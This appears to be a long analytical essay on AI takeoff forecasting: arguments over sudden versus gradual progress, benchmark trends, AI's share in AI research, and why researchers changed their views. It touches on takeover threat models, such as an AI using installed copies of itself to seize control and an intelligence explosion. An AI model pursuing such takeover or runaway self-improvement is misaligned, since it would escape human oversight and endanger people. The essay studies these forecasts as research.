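Other technologies are a poor guide to AI if AI is unusual. In 2018, before the count was complete, Grace wrote a review for AI Impacts of eleven arguments that AI progress was unusually likely to jump. Her most common reply was that the same argument would imply that ordinary products improve in jumps, which they usually do not.

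Easy copying, for example, could magnify a jump, but something else would have to cause it. A company that has built one AGI can quickly run many copies, especially since finding and training a system probably takes far more computation than running it. But all software is easy to copy, and a new audio player can spread to millions of machines without causing a jump, because it is only slightly better than the one it replaces.

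Similarly, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they might be far better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when these cars become common. Grace answered that people usually benefit from such skills earlier by working with machines, as drivers already do with computer navigation. She accepted that this does not work for every skill, since a driver cannot gain a computer's speed by working with it.

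Another argument is that steady technical progress can cross a threshold at which a product becomes much more valuable. In Grace's example, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second, when existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Bullet speed might therefore jump without a jump in value for money, because the better gun would cost so much more. She also doubted that human ability is a threshold of this kind, since people's skills vary and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times.

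AGI might also be so new that it starts at a high level, just as the first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide. Grace replied that if the new ability mattered, it would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that such jumps are rare.

She gave much the same answer as Christiano to the arguments from human evolution and brain size, and added that people may owe their success more to sharing discoveries than to individual intelligence. If intelligence depended on one simple algorithm, finding it could bring a huge advance, but people have discovered many simple things without causing a jump. She had not checked whether AlphaZero was a jump in the ability of one program to play several games. A confirmed jump in recent AI, on a measure that people had been trying to improve, would have made her expect more jumps.

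The remaining argument was the intelligence explosion. Grace observed that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast enough to dominate the world. She thought the argument could become strong if someone modelled the loop's quantities and found that they implied very fast growth.

Her comparison with other products works well against arguments that apply to any product. It is weaker against the arguments about a single algorithm and an intelligence explosion, because their supporters claim that AI differs from other products in the way that matters.

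### How one test can leap while an index climbs steadily

AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI itself. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in an image-recognition contest in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of the trend, though the trend was only two years old.

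A ten-year jump is a very demanding standard in a field that moves this fast. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later Epoch estimate is 14. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, more than three times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A sudden jump as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, about 24 points, would equal less than two years of progress, and AI Impacts would not have recorded it.

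Epoch found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so the trend became steeper without a jump.

Scores on individual tests can rise far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, and leaves it to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, gives a like-for-like score of 62.7% for Astra on 3 September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

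A steady rise in general ability can produce a leap like this. Epoch's index uses a relation of roughly this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test and *a* is how sharply scores on that test respond to ability. The score stays near zero while *C* is well below *D*, rises quickly as *C* passes *D*, and then levels off near 100%. Rearranging gives

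ln(score / (1 − score)) = *a*(*C* − *D*)

so if ability rises steadily, the logarithm of the odds should rise steadily too. The table applies this to the like-for-like results.

| Best result in 2026 | Score | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.3 |
| July | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 | −0.8 |
| September | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 | +0.5 |

The last column rises by about 4.5 in the first four months and about 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one a month in both periods. These three results are compatible with a steady climb, but they are too few to establish a trend. At that pace, a model would go from 1% to 99% on such a test in about nine months, while Epoch's index rose by only about 11 points. An index that combines many tests stays smooth because at any time some tests are near zero, others are nearly solved, and only a few have quickly rising scores.

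Gradualists can therefore point to the index, and to the model that scored 30%, between those that scored 0.5% and 62.7%. People who expect sudden takeoff can point out that developers had less than six months between almost complete failure and success on most of the test, and that nobody could have used the index to predict when that change would happen. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, makes the same point about when AI will reach the level at which it could kill everyone.

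Grace had expected jumpy narrow trends to average out into smoother broad ones, but noticed cases in which smooth narrow trends combined to produce a jump in a broader one. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly about as fast as the record ocean liners of 1909, but not nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes gradually improved in speed and range. When one first crossed nonstop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped. An AI might likewise get steadily better at research for years, then suddenly become far more useful when it can work long enough without a serious mistake.

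### AI's contribution to AI research

The record so far also comes from a period in which people did most of the research. In the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, Grace said she had mostly studied whether AI progress would jump before AI became very helpful for building more AI, and had not looked much at the intelligence explosion.

AI has since become a regular part of the work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents, which write and edit programs on their own, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Willison (2026), who reproduced OpenAI's chart, guessed that the steep rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

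These figures measure how much the companies use AI, but not how much it speeds up their progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compared an AI agent to a robot that picks only low-hanging apples. If people would soon have picked those apples anyway, counting the robot's apples exaggerates what it adds.

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists went on to ask what it would take for AI to speed up its own development indefinitely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, from a self-sustaining acceleration. AI has long had feedback loops. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can keep progress speeding up even when human labor, training computation and other outside inputs stop growing. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses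 the risks of leading AI systems, two of the economists wrote that they wanted to know whether to expect AI's already rapid progress to accelerate.

A simplified loop shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that making AI 1% better increases research effort by *e*%, that 1% more effort speeds up progress by *p*%, and that each 1% improvement makes further progress *d*% slower because the easy ideas are gone. If *A* is the quality of AI and all outside inputs are fixed, then

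growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*ep* − *d*)

Progress speeds up by itself only if *ep* is greater than *d*. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.3. If *e* is 0.4, AI is a real help, but progress will slow down unless companies keep adding people and chips. If *e* rises to 0.8, progress speeds up even if they add none.

In September 2026, Cunningham and his colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI into AI research was getting stronger but was not yet self-sustaining. If so, all the evidence on AI progress comes from before the feedback could sustain itself. While *e* is 0.4, companies can produce a smooth trend by steadily adding people and chips, whatever would happen at 0.8. People who expect a later explosion and people who don't can both predict that trend, so it is not evidence for either view.

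Grace noted that an explosion would start suddenly only if AI went abruptly from very bad at improving itself to very good at it. If *e* rises slowly instead, the acceleration will be mild at first. The feedback has been strengthening gradually, which is some evidence against a sudden start, but not evidence about how steep the acceleration will eventually become.

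## What explains the change: evidence, argument, turnover or wording

A few people have publicly explained how their view of takeoff changed. Their accounts are the best evidence of why opinion moved, because survey totals and company plans rarely include reasons. The earliest is in Brian Tomasik's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. Kokotajlo gave his in late 2021, in a comment on the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

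The table lists these two with Yudkowsky and Christiano themselves. It leaves out anyone whose change of mind only other people have reported.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Reason given | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Leaned towards Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI pulling ahead | A gradual takeoff, spread through society, is "pretty likely" | A friend's argument about computing power, then reading about AI | Early 2014 |
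| Yudkowsky | AI would have to improve itself to get beyond human ability | Developers might get somewhat beyond it by scaling alone | Simple designs generalised sooner, and gained more from computation, than he had expected | By September 2021 |
| Kokotajlo | Less inclined to expect a fast takeoff | A fast takeoff is more likely | Powerful AI seemed close, but the economy was not speeding up | Late 2021 |
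| Christiano | 30% on a fast takeoff by his own test, and a higher chance of a sudden jump than he gave later | 40–50% on a fast takeoff, but under 10% on a sudden jump | The rapid growth of AI's output, which bears only on the first figure | 2018 to 2023 |

Tomasik gave up the sudden scenario and Yudkowsky gave up part of it, while Kokotajlo moved towards a fast takeoff. Christiano came to think a fast takeoff was more likely and a jump less likely. These four accounts can't show how common each change was, because most people who change their minds never write about it. They do suggest that arguments mattered most at first and that results from AI systems mattered more later. New people joining the field and new definitions could also make the gradual view look more common, even if nobody changed their forecast.

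### Results from AI systems

If results from AI systems changed people's minds, the changes should come soon after AlphaGo or GPT-3, and people should mention such results. Yudkowsky's account fits this well, but Tomasik changed his mind more than a year before AlphaGo beat a professional. Christiano's belief in gradual progress is probably about as old. In a passage that seems to date from 2014, Tomasik quotes him as thinking it unlikely that "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments in AI" would bring it to superhuman levels. Christiano and AI Impacts published their main arguments in February 2018, more than two years before GPT-3. AI results may therefore have strengthened the gradual view, but they did not start it.

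Some people became more confident that takeoff would be continuous. *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, by someone who had recently started a PhD, covers a period mostly after 2022. Its author had become even more confident in a "pretty continuous" takeoff and had found GPT-4 about as impressive as expected.

A run of unsurprising results is weaker evidence than it seems. Christiano compared the dispute to one between Alice, who thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob, who thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment between 0 and 1. If the world still exists at time 0.5, the odds have shifted twofold in Alice's favor, and by 0.9 they have shifted tenfold. As with Christiano's revenue measure, gradualists are in Alice's position. Each year without a jump is slight evidence for their view, but there would also be such years if a jump were still to come. Opinion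 was therefore likely to drift somewhat towards the gradual view before takeoff, whichever side was right.

AI results sometimes pushed the same person in opposite directions. Open-source chess programs moved Yudkowsky some way towards Hanson's view, and AlphaGo later moved him back.

### Arguments and historical studies

If arguments changed people's minds, people should be able to name the argument, and their views should change soon after they hear it. Tomasik's account is the clearest example. He had favored Yudkowsky's scenario because he respected Yudkowsky's opinions, and he had not thought much about the details. In early 2014 a friend pointed out that computing power severely limits human-level minds, and suggested that AI would advance slowly and spread through society instead of staying with one team.

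Tomasik found more support in his reading and his own experience. Machine-learning programs seemed to depend more on their data than on their algorithms, and handling more data takes more hardware, which generally improves steadily. An argument from J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI and nanotechnology, also impressed him. According to Hall, an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do.

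Tomasik still thought an AI might become a useful program that millions of people installed, and then use its copies to take control. In his view, an AI with only human-level ability might manage this without rapid self-improvement.

Tomasik had held his earlier view largely on trust, and others probably had too. Introducing its 2020 interview with Garfinkel, 80,000 Hours noted that the arguments for AI risk had motivated millions of dollars of philanthropy and many career changes. Garfinkel thought the classic versions had received too little scrutiny for that level of investment. If many people had accepted them without checking each step, a few good objections could have changed a lot of minds quickly.

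The online discussion of Christiano's 2018 essay contains several more accounts, which are left out of the table because they are not attributed to named people here. One reader moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly because of the passage on chimpanzees. This reader had not noticed how little evolution had selected chimpanzees for general intelligence. Another reader, who already knew Christiano's basic view, moved away from expecting a continuous takeoff because they had expected such a careful defence of it to be more convincing.

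Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments. Suppose a reader gives continuity a 60% chance and knows that they are about to read a defence of it. If a strong defence would raise their estimate to 70%, a weak one would lower it to 50%, and the two are equally likely, the expected estimate is still 60%. If the reader expected the defence to raise their estimate on average, they should have raised it already. An argument can therefore be influential without persuading every reader.

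Another person, who summarised Garfinkel's interview for other members of the effective altruism movement, gave figures for how their own view had changed. Just after reading *Superintelligence*, they thought there was about a 50% chance of a hard takeoff in under six months. Their estimate was 10–30% before the interview and 5–20% after it. These estimates assumed that people would work on AI safety and that the world had not changed radically by then. Most of the fall happened before the interview, for reasons the summary does not give.

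Historical studies seem to have persuaded fewer people. Nobody in the table mentions AI Impacts' count of jumps in technology, and Grace moved slightly the other way because the count showed jumps to be more common than she had thought. Kokotajlo complained that both sides relied too much on swapping historical comparisons, in his own writing too. He wanted more detailed models of how AI would develop, and his first attempts at one were pushing him towards expecting a fast takeoff.

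Davidson, too, shifted his view slightly in response to an argument for sudden progress. The usual objection to the chimpanzee comparison is that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. Davidson therefore imagined that evolution had been selecting for speed, and had produced cheetahs and falcons and then, by a fluke, humans, who run slowly but build cars and rockets. In that case, a new species would have overtaken all others at the task evolution was selecting for.

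According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson thought such a history would be two to three times as likely if a new technique could suddenly make AI progress far faster. Someone who had given such a technique a 5% chance would raise that to about 10–14%. Davidson called this a relatively small update, because the history is imaginary and would be only one example even if it were real.

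One LessWrong participant thought gradual takeoff had gone from a minority to a majority view there, though not an overwhelming one, mainly because of Christiano. This is only an impression of what other people believed, but it fits readers' accounts, and Christiano's influence fits the timing of the change better than AI results do.

### New people in the field

Opinion in a field can also shift because new people join, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 15 of 20 researchers expect an abrupt takeoff. If 60 more people join and 15 of them expect one, the share falls from 75% to about 38%. If turnover explains the change, established members should have kept their opinions while newcomers hold different ones.

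There is some evidence that turnover contributed. MIRI kept most of its position and Hanson kept his, while safety research grew very quickly around them. The field's boundaries also widened. A reader of Adamczewski's summary pointed out that there were surely people in 2010 who worried mainly about the misuse of AI and said so. By 2019, safety researchers had begun to count them as colleagues.

Turnover cannot fully explain the change, because individuals also changed their minds. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they had become less worried about Bostrom's kind of scenario since their first year in the field, though their views on takeoff may not have changed.

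Many newcomers joined because of *Superintelligence* and similar arguments, which also complicates the turnover explanation, since their arrival should at first have made abrupt takeoff more popular. Turnover could have made it less popular only if these newcomers later changed their minds, or if enough others joined for different reasons, for example through ordinary machine-learning research. Finding out would have required asking people who joined in different years the same question at the same time.

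### Who worked for whom

A few people linked the funder to the organisations whose views seemed to agree. Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015, when he moved to Open Philanthropy, then still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on AI, joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020 to help start Anthropic. Christiano also advised Open Philanthropy. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

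In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI by then, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy and these laboratories therefore did not reach the same view independently. Suppose four groups expect a gradual takeoff, and each independent judgement would double the odds that they are right. Four independent judgements would raise the odds 16-fold, but if all four groups got their view from the same adviser, the odds would only double. The real case is somewhere in between, because the people involved also had their own evidence, including what they saw while building AI systems.

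The Oxford writers were not independent of one another either. Adamczewski wrote that many of the ideas in his essay were originally Garfinkel's, and he thanked Drexler and Shah for help with earlier drafts. Treating these four as separate support for the gradual view therefore counts some of the same conversations more than once. Adamczewski also did not assume he knew his colleagues' reasons, and suggested finding out which arguments actually motivated them.

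However, the dates do not suggest that Open Philanthropy's money created the gradual view. Christiano seems to have held it before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's Charter, published a year after Karnofsky joined the board, did not include the premise that progress would be continuous. The company did not state it clearly until 2022, after Amodei and Christiano had left. Leike and others who had worked on the same methods were still there, so the idea could have spread through shared research, but the staff could also have reached it separately.

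Open Philanthropy also funded people who disagreed with it, including MIRI, to which it gave $3.75 million in 2017. It helped fund AI Impacts and the Berkeley research centre where Shah was a student. Its money may have changed the balance of opinion without persuading anyone, by letting more people who held one view work full-time. But a funder that wanted to support only gradualists would have been unlikely to give MIRI that much.

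In 2023 Scott Alexander described the dispute on Astral Codex Ten as one between two schools, a gradualist one around Open Philanthropy and a sudden-takeoff one around MIRI. He suspected that forecasters tend to adjust their assumptions, perhaps without noticing, until a model gives a date their peers find sensible. He was less suspicious of Davidson's three-year takeoff because he thought there was no accepted figure for it to match. That is a fair defence of the three-year figure, but it does not apply to the model's assumption of continuity, which was the accepted view in Davidson's school.

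### New words for old forecasts

If only the definitions changed, people should have changed their labels but kept their forecasts. Alexander did something like this. He had called the kind of takeoff Davidson describes "slow", accepted that this was a misnomer, and offered his long summary of Davidson's model as "penance", but he did not report a change in what he expected.

The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from applying Bostrom's old definition to the new forecasts. Davidson, a leading gradualist, gave a best guess in 2023 that AI would take one to twelve months to go from human level to far beyond it. Under Bostrom's definition, that is a moderate takeoff, which Bostrom had considered likely in 2014.

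MIRI's view could sound slower than this. In the 2018 discussion of Christiano's essay, one commenter said they often summarized MIRI's position as AGI destroying or saving the world within five years of being developed. The commenter thought MIRI and Christiano disagreed less about months or years than about whether an earlier system would be nearly as capable as AGI in the ways that matter.

New definitions do not remove that disagreement. Tomasik used "soft" in the same sense for the view he had rejected and the one he adopted, so his expectations changed. Christiano's two figures also suggest a real change, since they could not have moved in opposite directions if "slow" and "continuous" meant the same thing.

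A new definition could also help an argument by removing a reason to reject it. The reader persuaded by the chimpanzee passage had associated slow takeoff with underestimating how capable AI could become. Once Christiano explained that slow takeoff meant more change, sooner, the reader could accept it and still expect enormous change. Another reader had assumed that believers in slow takeoff thought existing institutions would cope. The new definition removed these objections, though it did not persuade either reader by itself.

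Sammy Martin wrote the 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* partly to distinguish a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one. People often conflate the two, and anyone who had done so could seem to stop expecting a fast takeoff when they had only stopped expecting a discontinuous one. The problem persisted, and in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the widely used concepts that he wishes AI safety relied on less, because he finds them very unclear.

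### Sooner, or more suddenly

Some apparent changes of mind about takeoff were changes of mind about when AI would arrive. Views on the two can vary separately. Tomasik expected a gradual takeoff but gave human-level AI only about a 75% chance of arriving within roughly 300 years, if no major disaster intervened. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah also expected a gradual takeoff but very tentatively gave AGI about a 50% chance within two decades. He pictured an AI twice as capable as a human, then one three times as capable, then four, and would have been alarmed by an AI that went from below human level to 10,000 times human ability in a week.

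The success of scaling could affect beliefs about both timelines and the continuity of takeoff. *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years* reports slightly shorter timelines, because trends such as scaling had mostly continued. It also reports more confidence in a continuous takeoff. In 2017, MIRI took the success of large-scale training as a warning that AGI might come sooner. OpenAI's scaling laws later encouraged people who hoped to prepare for each model by studying the previous one. These reactions are compatible, because progress can be predictable and still leave too little time.

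Revising a view of takeoff can also lead someone to revise their view of timing. Cotra later moved her estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, partly because Davidson's report had convinced her, according to Astral Codex Ten. If AI helps with AI research before it reaches human level, it should reach that level earlier. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander calls the strength of this effect one of the largest gaps in his understanding, because self-improvement might stall for lack of computing power or might "go vertical".

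Kokotajlo's account shows how the same observation can lead different people to revise different beliefs. He argued that a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is hard to combine with AI that arrives soon. If human-level AI came in 2030, world output should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029. Growth should therefore probably have been speeding up by 2021, and it was not. Similarly, he argued that if existing methods could produce something extremely powerful with less than ten million times more computation, and investors were as alert as Christiano assumed, companies should already have been spending far more.

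According to Kokotajlo, Cotra and Christiano mostly concluded that AI was unlikely to arrive within ten years, while he mostly concluded that takeoff would not be slow, though each of them did a little of both. A hypothetical example shows why both responses can be reasonable. Two people each give a fast takeoff a 50% chance, regardless of when AI arrives, but one expects AI late and the other expects it soon. Both then learn that growth is not speeding up, so they rule out AI arriving early with a slow takeoff.

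| | Expects AI late | Expects AI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, before | 25% | 80% |
| Chance that AI comes soon, after | 14% | 67% |
| Chance of a fast takeoff, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a fast takeoff, after | 57% | 83% |

The first person mainly learns that AI is further off, since their estimate of the chance that it comes soon falls by almost half. The second mainly learns that takeoff will probably be fast. They started with the same view of takeoff and saw the same evidence, but they now disagree about it by 26 percentage points, only because they had different expectations of when AI would arrive.
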